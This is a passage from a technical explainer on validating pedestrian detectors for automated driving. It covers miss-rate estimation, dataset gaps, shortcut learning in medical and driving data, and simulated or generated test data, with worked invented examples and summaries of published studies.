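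These were toy problems with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%, and a radar differs from a camera far more than two networks given the same image differ from each other. But real channels also share difficulties, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Redundancy still makes a car safer, because even with a correlation of 0.6, two channels that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss only about 0.6%. Proving a very low miss rate still takes a lot of test data, though, unless engineers can argue from physics that the channels fail for different reasons.

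### Estimates based on an operational profile

Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers knew beforehand. For reliability estimates, they usually start from an operational profile, which is the software engineers' name for the operational distribution. The tester gives each condition a prior, a probability distribution for its miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, and the detector misses k out of n pedestrians, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here is an invented example with a much better detector:

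| | Day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in use | 70% | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| Missed in the test | 2 of 10,000 | 4 of 5,000 | 0 of 200 |
| Estimated miss rate | 0.030% | 0.100% | 0.495% |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 0.0210% | 0.0285% | 0.0074% |

The overall estimate is 0.057%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.09%. Rainy nights contribute to the estimate even though the detector missed nobody in them, because 200 pedestrians are too few to rule out a high miss rate. With only one condition and no misses, the Bayesian upper bound is also about 3/n. The calculation assumes independent trials, so clustered frames must again count for less.

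Critics of such estimates object to the prior. Another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero and one, lowers the estimate for rainy nights from 0.495% to 0.249%. The choice has much less effect on the daytime rate, because the prior matters most where test data are scarce. A prior can also be an advantage, since it lets engineers use results from earlier versions of the detector, as long as they can justify applying those results to the current version.

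The more serious objection is that the profile is uncertain. If a wet winter raises the share of rainy nights from 1.5% to 15%, at the expense of dry ones, the overall estimate rises from 0.057% to 0.110% without any change to the detector or its test results. Testers can give the shares a probability distribution too. For example, if 45 of 3,000 randomly sampled pedestrians were out on rainy nights, the estimated share is 1.5%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. But this range reflects only sampling error in last year's data. The 15% share in a wet winter lies far outside it, and the profile leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

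For the listed conditions, testers can instead calculate the miss rate for every profile they consider possible and collect more data where the result varies most, which in the example is on rainy nights. If the test data included 5,000 pedestrians on rainy nights instead of 200, and the detector found them all, the overall estimate would be 0.050% with the original profile and 0.039% in the wet winter. The exact share of rainy nights would then hardly affect the estimate.

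## Training data and spurious correlations

A pedestrian detector's training examples are its specification, which is incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The National Academies point out that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness: an input that lies between training examples should get an answer that lies between theirs. If the examples show adults at 20 and 40 metres, the detector will probably find an adult at 30, but its response to a wheelchair user is unpredictable if the examples include none. A programmer who notices such a gap in a written specification can ask the customer what to do, whereas a training algorithm produces some behaviour for the missing case without an error message.

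Finding 3-4 of the National Academies report calls for specifying both the amount of training data for each machine-learned component and the "dimensions of variability" the data must exhibit, such as people's height, clothing and posture. Both are needed because a dataset could meet a requirement on amount with ten thousand images of one person, or a requirement on variety with only ten images of ten different people.

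### From an accuracy target to an amount of data

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy changes with the amount of training data. To draw one, engineers train the same detector on larger and larger sets and test each version on the same images. Here is an invented curve for rainy nights:

| Training pedestrians on rainy nights | Miss rate on rainy nights |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0% |
| 400 | 14.5% |
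| 1,600 | 8.25% |

The first fourfold increase lowers the miss rate by 12.5 points and the second by 6.25. If every further fourfold increase brings half the previous gain, all future gains add up to 6.25 points, and the miss rate approaches 2% without ever reaching it. For n training pedestrians, the curve (in per cent) is

miss rate = 2 + 250 / √n

A 5% target requires 250/√n = 3, or about 6,900 pedestrians. A 3% target requires 62,500, nine times as many, and no amount of such data achieves 2%. The National Academies describe the choice of target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining errors and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design. For example, a manufacturer might accept 5% and make the car drive more slowly in the rain.

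The committee calls uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from causes such as sensor noise, inconsistent labels or people hidden behind vans. The 2% floor is aleatoric, though engineers may still be able to lower it with a better camera or more careful annotators.

Extrapolating from three points is risky. If the last measurement had been 9.25% instead of 8.25%, the same calculation would give a floor of about 5.5%, and the 5% target would look unattainable. That one-point difference could easily be chance, because a test on 1,000 pedestrians has a margin of error of 1.7 points at this miss rate. The extrapolation also depends on the next 5,000 pedestrians being as varied as the first 1,600 along the dimensions of variability.

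### One requirement and the JAAD videos

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive such dimensions from a requirement on the whole car. Their example is a self-driving car approaching a UK pedestrian crossing by day, in variable weather.

1. **The car** must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
2. **The detector** must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it when the car is 50 metres away. It may miss each one in at most one frame out of five, and must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must also cope with defined faults, such as a scratched lens.
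3. **The data** must meet 14 requirements, which make them relevant to the task, complete, accurately labelled and balanced.

The 50 metres are meant to be the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h for a car that slows by 20 km/h per second. Such a car stops in 25 metres, so the requirement includes a margin of 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, which may or may not be intentional.

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their list. These are some of the results:

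| Requirement on the data | What JAAD contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of crossing found in the UK | No pelican crossings, a British type with signals | No |
| Types of pedestrian found in the UK | Children and a man with a pushchair, but no people with disabilities and no umbrellas | No |
| A camera like the car's, in a similar position | Compatible resolution, mounted below the mirror instead of above it | Yes |
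| A sufficient range of weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog or sunset | No |
| A sufficient range of distances | Mostly people very close to the car | No |
| Examples of system faults | None | No |
| Correct labels | No information on how anyone checked them | Unknown |

The "yes" is lenient, because Gauerhof and colleagues themselves warn that lenses on different cameras can distort an image differently, and JAAD's videos come from consumer cameras.

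They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false alarms. For unobstructed pedestrians, it was 8% among those 100 to 200 pixels high and 47% among those 50 to 75 pixels high. The detector did worst on small figures, of which JAAD has few, but small figures are also harder to recognise, so the missing data may not be the only cause. A learning curve for distant pedestrians would help to settle this. If the miss rate is still falling as training images of them are added, more images will reduce it further. Even the 50-pixel figures may not be far enough away, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier blur calculation, an adult at 50 metres is only about 35 pixels high.

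Five of the 14 requirements require a "sufficient range" of something but give no number. They were precise enough to rule out JAAD, which has no fog, but two engineers could disagree about whether a dataset with 40 foggy images passes. Finding 3-4 calls for the missing number, which engineers can get from a learning curve.

In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but this is impossible with a neural network. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) instead proposes explicit links between the products of each development stage. An engineer could then trace the 50-metre requirement to the images of distant pedestrians, and from there to the miss rate for those pedestrians.

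### Finding and closing gaps

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, turn this kind of check into a repeated procedure. They write the distribution of the data as

p(x, y, o) = p(o) · p(y | o) · p(x | y, o)

where o stands for the conditions, y for the label and x for the image. Each term can have a gap of its own:

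| Term | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p(o) | The conditions themselves | Hardly any images of rainy nights |
| p(y given o) | Some labels under those conditions | Nearly all images of rainy nights contain a pedestrian |
| p(x given y, o) | Visual variety | All pedestrians on rainy nights wear the same raincoat |

Coverage measures that count combinations of conditions would reveal only the gap in p(o). The procedure works as follows:

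1. Derive the critical conditions from the ODD and the safety requirements, and build a test set for them.
2. For each set of conditions, check whether P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α. Here s is the model's performance, τ is the target, and α is the accepted probability of falling short of it.
3. If the check fails, find out whether the model is deficient or the test data are too few to tell.
4. If more training data would cure the deficiency, generate synthetic images of those conditions, add them to the training set, retrain the model and test again.

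Step 3 prevents the common mistake of reading every failed check as evidence that the detector is deficient. Suppose testing must show, with 95% confidence, that the detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians, and it finds all 20 in the test set for rainy nights. It still fails the check, because a detector that finds only 90% of pedestrians would find all 20 about one time in eight. In this case, more test data is needed. If the detector instead misses 200 out of 2,000 pedestrians, it is clearly deficient.

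Moustafa and colleagues present a concept without experiments, so nobody knows yet how many rounds it takes or how often the new images help. Their argument that even small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the overall risk is also weak, because their own formula weights each subgroup by its frequency. If 1.5% of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, raising the miss rate for that group by two percentage points raises the overall miss rate by 0.03 points. A better reason to close such gaps is that the overall miss rate hides them.

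### How filling a gap can create a shortcut

Suppose the developers lack images of pedestrians in the rain and send out a crew on wet days to film some. The training set might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Scenes with a pedestrian | Scenes without | Share with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Rain | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The crew has filled the gap in p(o) but introduced one in p(y | o). Wet asphalt strongly predicts a pedestrian in these data, so a model that uses it makes fewer training errors. On real roads, where rain does not make pedestrians more likely, the same model would raise false alarms whenever it rains and might miss pedestrians on dry days.

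*ShortcutProbe* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as a link between the prediction target and an attribute that is present in the training samples but does not truly predict the target. The usual example is a model that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. The National Academies mention a model that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

The data-generation process can create a spurious correlation through circumstance or selection. Circumstance creates one if, for example, bears happen to live where it snows. Selection creates one if a film crew's choice of scenes connects rain with pedestrians. In a causal graph, the connection between rain and pedestrians runs through the decision to keep a scene. A model that relies on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut.

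### Pneumonia and the hospital's name

The best-documented shortcuts come from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

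The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The network's AUC of 0.931 depended heavily on where the images came from. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied 80% of the others. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient therefore achieves an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital system, where this rule is no better than chance, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network correctly identified the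 source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each system. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from either system and the same overall rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two:

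| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates are equal across the original hospitals, knowing the hospital doesn't help the model predict pneumonia, and the test at those hospitals predicts the result in Indiana almost exactly. As the rates become more unequal, the model scores better at the original hospitals. It is less certain that it also gets worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the margins of error there are about 0.09.

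Spurious correlations can arise even in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). A vehicle fleet's data has the same weakness if one car, with its own camera, does all the night driving.

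### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

The hospital strongly predicted the label in the pneumonia data, but in early datasets for detecting COVID-19, the source determined the label completely. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the left and right markers, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

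DeGrave and colleagues' models had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their advantage over guessing on a second dataset from Spain. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish dataset because its positive and negative images came from the same region, but models trained on it did just as badly when tested on the first dataset. The AUCs for the two cross-tests were 0.70 and 0.76.

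They then edited the images to find out what the models relied on. In one case, they pasted the marker from a positive image onto a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four raised it more.

An ordinary test set would not have revealed the fault found in either study. Both studies kept each patient's images in a single set, which prevents leakage from training to test. But a test set from the same sources contains the same markers, associated with the disease in the same way, so using them raises a model's score. In the rain example, a random split would put wet roads with pedestrians in both the training and test sets.

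Testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut if the same correlation exists there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals. If more men than women have a lung disease at both the training and test hospitals, a model can score well at both by recognising sex, without detecting any sign of illness in the lungs.

### Buses, lorries and backgrounds

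Object detectors also learn shortcuts. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) examines buses and trucks, which are predominantly white in its data. Its training sets tied colour to vehicle type with a strength of 75% to 90%, and its test images were unbiased. The detectors' dependence on colour changed with the bias, and the study concludes that detectors may rely too much on colour or background when training data are systematically biased.

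A shortcut may affect only part of the output. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes models that outline an object correctly but mislabel it once the correlated cue changes. For emergency braking, mistaking a pedestrian for a post matters even if the outline is perfect, while confusing a bus with a lorry hardly matters.

### Equal test scores, different models

A model can fail even when its training data contain no misleading correlation, because the data may be consistent with several solutions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on test data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data.

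They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs and changed only the random starting values. They did the same 30 times with the final training stage of BiT, a larger pretrained model. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
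| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

On standard images, the runs had nearly the same accuracy. On pixelated images, ResNet-50's accuracy varied roughly twenty times as much between runs, and a run's accuracy on standard images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 but at least as unpredictable under altered contrast.

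D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a medical model designed for real use, which detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting values. They varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

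In a safety case, test results apply only to the trained parameters that were tested. If engineers retrain a pedestrian detector, even on identical data, they have to repeat the tests for unusual conditions such as blur and glare, because an unchanged overall miss rate does not show that the new version handles those conditions like the old one.

### Remedies and their limits

Finding 3-6 of the National Academies report states that developers need to test machine-learned components for spurious correlations, which requires better test data and better explanation methods. The four main remedies work best in combination.

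In the rain example, the crew could break the correlation by filming another 3,750 wet scenes without pedestrians, which would bring the share of wet scenes with pedestrians down to 20%, as on dry days. More data with the same correlation would not help, a point that *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also makes about X-rays. However, someone has to suspect the correlation before the crew can collect data to break it.

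Developers can search a dataset for shortcuts before they train a perception model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that each look for one suspicious property. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, that property is a possible shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A vehicle manufacturer could similarly try to predict whether a scene contains a pedestrian from the camera log, without the image. Because each detective finds only the property it was built for, other shortcuts can go undetected.

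**Reweighting.** Instead of filming again, the developers could count each of the 50 wet scenes without a pedestrian 76 times. This also brings the share to 20%, but if those 50 scenes come from two streets, the model may learn those streets. Reweighting also requires a record of which images have the suspicious attribute, and *ShortcutProbe* notes that the attribute is hard to identify without such labels. If the crew had filmed no empty wet scenes, there would be nothing to reweight. The COVID-19 datasets had this problem. Joseph Janizek, a co-author of the study, told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that the usual mitigation techniques do not work when the outcome and the data source are perfectly associated.

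**Altered backgrounds.** The National Academies suggest changing the backgrounds of test images, and also of training images to break accidental correlations. If a detector finds a person in front of a hedge but not in front of a wall, it relies on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested this approach in training, using synthetic images of four types of vehicle in four settings, such as pickup trucks off-road. Most standard methods failed almost completely when the pairings of vehicle and setting changed. Swapping backgrounds worked nearly as well as the best method, which was given exact outlines of the vehicles. The study attributes the remaining difference mainly to imperfect separation of vehicle and background.

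Swapping cannot remove a shortcut on the object itself, such as the colour of a bus, or one that affects the whole picture, such as blur. Careless cut-outs may also leave visible edges, which the model can learn as a new shortcut.

**Explanation methods.** A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the corner markers and the edges of the image, and the researchers used this to choose what to edit. On some images, though, the maps highlighted the lungs, so a reviewer who saw only those would have been reassured. A map also doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area the model used. If it highlights a pedestrian's jacket, the colour, the shape or a reflective strip could be responsible, and finding out which requires testing the model on edited images. The National Academies compare explanation methods to debuggers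 for data and note that they are similarly labour-intensive.

All four remedies address correlations that someone has anticipated or found. The committee wants a guarantee that every relationship a model learns has a causal basis. Methods for this exist, but they often require controlled interventions, and it would be too dangerous to collect the data by sending pedestrians in front of moving cars at random.

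### Separate teams for training and test data

If one team specifies both the training and test datasets, whatever it forgets is missing from both. A team that doesn't think of fog will train and test a detector without it, and report a low miss rate that doesn't cover fog. The National Academies therefore want a separate verification and validation team with its own data requirements and its own data collectors. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, because good agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid.

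The overlap between two teams' lists of relevant factors gives a rough estimate of how many factors both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 factors and the other 35, with 28 in common. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40 factors, or 70%. If its 35 factors are also 70% of all the relevant factors, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 47, so about three are missing from both.

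This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all factors are equally easy to think of. Teams that start from the same ISO taxonomy will share its omissions, and the estimate will be too low. The teams also need separate recordings. If both use the same fleet's archive, the film crew's pedestrians in the rain will end up in both the training set and the test set, even if each team wrote its list carefully.

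## Simulated and generated data

The developers of a simulator write the data-generation process themselves, whereas the operator of a test fleet has to reconstruct how its recordings arose. The developers choose the factors, such as light, rain and clothing, and the probability of each value. The labels are exact, because the program that places a pedestrian behind a van can also compute which pixels show the person. Rare scenes are no harder to generate than common ones, and dangerous scenes put no one at risk. Developers can also change one factor and hold all others fixed, which is almost impossible on a real road.

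It is still unknown whether the detector makes the same errors on simulated images as on real ones. Developers can choose which scenes to simulate, but they can only imitate how light, lens and sensor turn a scene into pixels.

### Scenes written as programs

A scenario language describes a distribution over scenes as a short program. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present one in which a program for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

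```
param weather = Discrete({'CLEAR': 95, 'RAIN': 5})
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
Pedestrian left of spot by Range(0.5, 2)
require (distance from ego to spot) < 50
```

The first line gives rain a 5% probability. The second puts the camera car at a random point on a road, facing along the lane, which is the default for cars. The next two pick a random visible point on the kerb and place a pedestrian in the road, 0.5 to 2 metres from that point. The last line keeps only scenes in which the point is less than 50 metres from the camera car. Scenic also rejects scenes with overlapping objects.

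To produce a scene, the software draws all the random values, checks the requirements and starts again if any fails. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. Rejecting some scenes changes the probabilities of the rest. If 40% of draws pass, each scene that passes is 2.5 times as likely as the ranges in the program imply. A requirement that fails more often in the rain would push the share of rainy scenes below 5%.

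A simulator then turns each scene into an image. For their main test in 2020, Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with 13 car models and 14 kinds of weather. They trained a car detector on 4,000 images from general scenarios and tested it on new images from the same scenarios, and on two special sets:

| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
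| Good conditions (noon, sunny) | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Bad conditions (midnight, rainy) | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On images of rainy nights, the detector missed no more cars than on the general set, but 27% of its reported boxes were wrong, compared with 17%. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few rainy nights. The test changed the time and the weather together, so it cannot show which of them caused the false alarms. The training images also came from the game, so the figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real streets.

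Scenic is more informative when it varies one thing at a time. In one image, the detector had reported a single car as three. Fremont and colleagues wrote variations of that scene and generated 150 images of each. Precision was 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour, 62.8% when they shifted its position and angle slightly, and 50.5% when they varied the background. Precision stayed low with different backgrounds, so the background was not the main problem. Further variations suggested that the problem was cars close to the camera, so the researchers replaced a tenth of the training images with images of close cars. Precision on the general set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, but recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%, which might be a bad trade-off for emergency braking.

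### Estimating rare failures with few runs

Importance sampling lets testers simulate dangerous scenes far more often than they occur and still estimate the failure rate in use. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scene and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

R = Σ p(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by another distribution q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

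R = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenes drawn from q. Testers can therefore draw n scenes from q, weight each failure by p/q, and divide the total by n. The only condition is that q can produce every scene that occurs in use and makes the system fail.

In an invented example, a failure means that the detector misses a pedestrian throughout an approach. It fails in 20% of approaches that combine headlight glare, rain on the windscreen and dark clothes, and never in others. Each of the three factors is present in 10% of approaches, so the testers put the share of hard approaches at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. They simulate 1,000 approaches, half of them hard:

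| | Hard approaches | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Share in use (p) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the simulation (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure (p/q) | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 500 runs | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 approaches, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. If the testers had drawn 1,000 approaches from p instead, they would have had an 82% chance of seeing no failures. They would have needed about 550,000 runs from p to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

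The method is unreliable if the testers are wrong about where failures occur. If the system also fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary approaches, the true rate is 0.0003. The 500 ordinary runs have only a 5% chance of including one of these failures, so the estimate usually stays near 0.0002. If one does occur, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.0022.

A wrong p is worse, because nothing in the simulation reveals it. Multiplying the three shares is correct only if the factors are independent, and people may well wear dark coats more often in the rain. With each factor at 10%, the true share of hard approaches could be anything from zero to 10%. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate is one in 500. The simulation still gives one in 5,000 with a standard error of 9%, and more runs reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

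Testers can find the joint share only by recording how often the factors occur together on real roads, though a causal graph can show which factors are likely to do so. Because p affects the estimate only through the weights, testers can recompute the estimate for other values of p without new runs, provided they stored each scene's settings.

Failure counts from a search must be corrected for how often the tested situation occurs in ordinary driving. Fremont and colleagues simulated a self-driving agent, without its perception system, turning right while another car ran a red light. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and the agent came within five metres of the other car in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. Converting these figures into a failure rate for ordinary driving requires knowing how often drivers run red lights in that situation.

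### Comparing errors on matched scenes

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real data to differences in objects, surroundings, sensors, backgrounds and the composition of scenes. For validation, the most direct measure is to run the detector on real scenes and on simulated copies of them, and compare its errors person by person. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pedestrians:

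| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 12 | 8 |
| Found in reality | 3 | 977 |

The miss rates are fairly close, at 2.0% in reality and 1.5% in simulation. But only 12 of the 20 real misses also occurred in simulation, and 3 of the 15 simulated misses did not occur in reality. Even if the two rates were equal, the misses could be entirely different.

Testers can use such pairs to correct a larger simulation. If the detector misses 1.4% of 100,000 other simulated pedestrians, adding the 0.5-point difference between the real and simulated miss rates in the pairs gives 1.9%. The 95% margin of error is about 0.65 points, compared with 0.87 for the 1,000 real images alone. The extra simulated pedestrians help only modestly because the detector's results on the real and simulated images in a pair differ too often.

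Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, counted such disagreements for 90 KITTI images. They made three synthetic versions of each image, one in the style of the driving simulator CARLA and two that a generator drew from the outlines or the depth of the scene. They ignored small, distant objects, since missing those is rarely dangerous. After they had tuned contrast, brightness and sharpness to minimise the disagreements, these remained:

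| Detector | CARLA style | From outlines | From depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

Even the best combinations left more than one disagreement per image, and this probably understates the disagreement because Cheng and colleagues chose the settings on the same 90 images. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a simulator that suits one detector may give misleading results for another.

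A synthetic image that looks realistic may still give a different result from a real one. The results are guaranteed to match only if the two images differ by less than the change in pixels that the network can tolerate, and for some networks that change is too small for people to see.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared ten learned generators on 96 KITTI scenes and found that an image's appearance can even be misleading. Three generators produced visibly failed images, yet one of them had the best agreement with the real images on where the car can drive, with an overlap of 0.58. The baseline generator, whose images were closest to their targets, reached only 0.38.

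Safaei and colleagues then asked whether a model uses the same evidence in both images. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output, and mapped where the pixels changed. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, apparent similarity was high but the maps differed greatly. A steering model might, for instance, steer correctly in both images by following the lane markings in the real one and an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. Its success in the simulator would then not show that it can follow lane markings. The count of 426 depends on the chosen cut-offs, and a second way of computing the maps often ranked the generators differently, so the maps are better suited to finding suspicious cases than to choosing a generator.

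Calibrating simulated lidar to a specific device matters a great deal. In *VisionSIM* (2026), modelling how a commercial lidar responds to light, including glare, reduced the simulated lidar's range error by about 1.53 metres. That is three times the position error that Gauerhof and colleagues allowed for their pedestrian detector.

The contents of the scene can matter as much as the sensor. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines digital twins, or simulated copies, of two real sites with roadside lidars. The twins contained no walking pedestrians, their scans had about 220,000 points compared with 50,000 in the test scans, and one twin was misaligned with its real sensor. Correcting such differences improved the detector, but the improvement on test data was typically only a quarter to three quarters of that on validation data. It was about 85% when the validation and test scans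 came from the same recording sessions.

Developers can match simulated scenes to real ones only for conditions they have already recorded, which is a problem for rare scenes, where simulation is most useful. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume their calibration carries over to new scenarios. A simulator whose errors match real ones on dry streets by day may still be wrong about a child running through heavy rain at night.

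### The German pedestrian datasets

The German research project KI Absicherung, which developed methods for validating pedestrian detection, produced two of the best-documented synthetic datasets, SynPeDS and VALERIE. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes how the VALERIE data was generated. Software lays out streets and houses, places cars and people at specified densities, sets the time of day, and renders the image with physically based lighting. For each person, it records the position, the distance from the camera, and the fraction of the person hidden from view.

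Grau and Hagn trained the same segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, separately on four synthetic datasets and tested each version on five real ones. Training on VALERIE22 gave the best result on three of the real datasets, including Cityscapes. SynPeDS gave a worse result on Cityscapes, although its makers had designed it to resemble that dataset. The comparison shows which synthetic data are useful for training, but not whether a detector makes the same mistakes on synthetic and real streets.

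*Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) investigated how the two datasets differ from real ones. The Fréchet Inception distance, a common measure of similarity between image collections, did not reliably predict how well a training set would work, because a set with a better score could produce a worse network. Simulating the camera's flaws was more useful. Adding blur, colour fringes, noise and exposure control to SynPeDS, and tuning them to Cityscapes, raised the network's score on real Cityscapes images by about 7%.

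Variety among the simulated people also mattered. Modelling a convincing person is expensive, so synthetic datasets reuse the same few people. As VALERIE added more people, a network trained on its images came within 1% of one trained on real Cityscapes images at recognising people, but it remained far behind when measured over all classes together.

A simulator's rule for placing people can create a spurious correlation, as can a film crew's choice of what to record. In one part of SynPeDS, nearly all pedestrians stood on the pavement. Hagn showed a person standing in the road to a network trained on this data, and the network labelled the asphalt under the person's feet as pavement. Plotting the pedestrians' positions in the dataset explained the mistake, because they formed two sharp parallel lines. Making the same plot from real recordings would have required measuring the positions first.

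Hagn also used VALERIE to test detectors trained on real photographs, looking for simulated people whom the detectors missed even though their size, contrast and visibility should have made them easy to detect. Detectors trained on two different European datasets missed, among others, a man in traditional Arab clothing. The clothing may be the cause, but engineers still need photographs of real people in such clothes to confirm this, since the simulated figure may be unusual in other ways.

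### Learned generators and world models

In a conventional simulator, people write the rules that turn a scene into an image, whereas a learned generator infers those rules from recordings. A driving world model is a learned generator that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions, so a simulated car can drive through the generated scene. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) and the Waymo World Model (2026) are examples.

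Developers have good reasons to use such tools. A generator does not need an expensive 3D model of each person, and it learns the look of real cameras from real images. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021), Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, who included engineers from Volkswagen, add that testers could create any scene a regulator asks for, such as a child jumping into the street. Their generator produces a street image from a map that labels each region, for example as road or person. They first test it on label maps of real streets, so that they can compare the results with those from real images. If the results agree, they feed it label maps from a simulator. They argue that simulated and real label maps differ much less than simulated and real images do.

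On Cityscapes, the correlation between a segmentation network's scores on real and generated images was about 0.7 for both cars and people, so scenes that were difficult in reality tended to be difficult in the generated version. But correlation does not measure whether the scores are equally high. It could be 1.0 even if every error rate were half as high on the generated images. The kinds of error also differed, and a simple set of rules could usually classify an input as real or generated from the network's output. Cityscapes was also a favourable test, because both the generator and the network were trained on it.

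*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) uses a generator to make simulator images look realistic. DETR3D, a detector trained on real images, reached an average precision of nearly 70% on these generated images. The test covered cars, buses and lorries, but no pedestrians.

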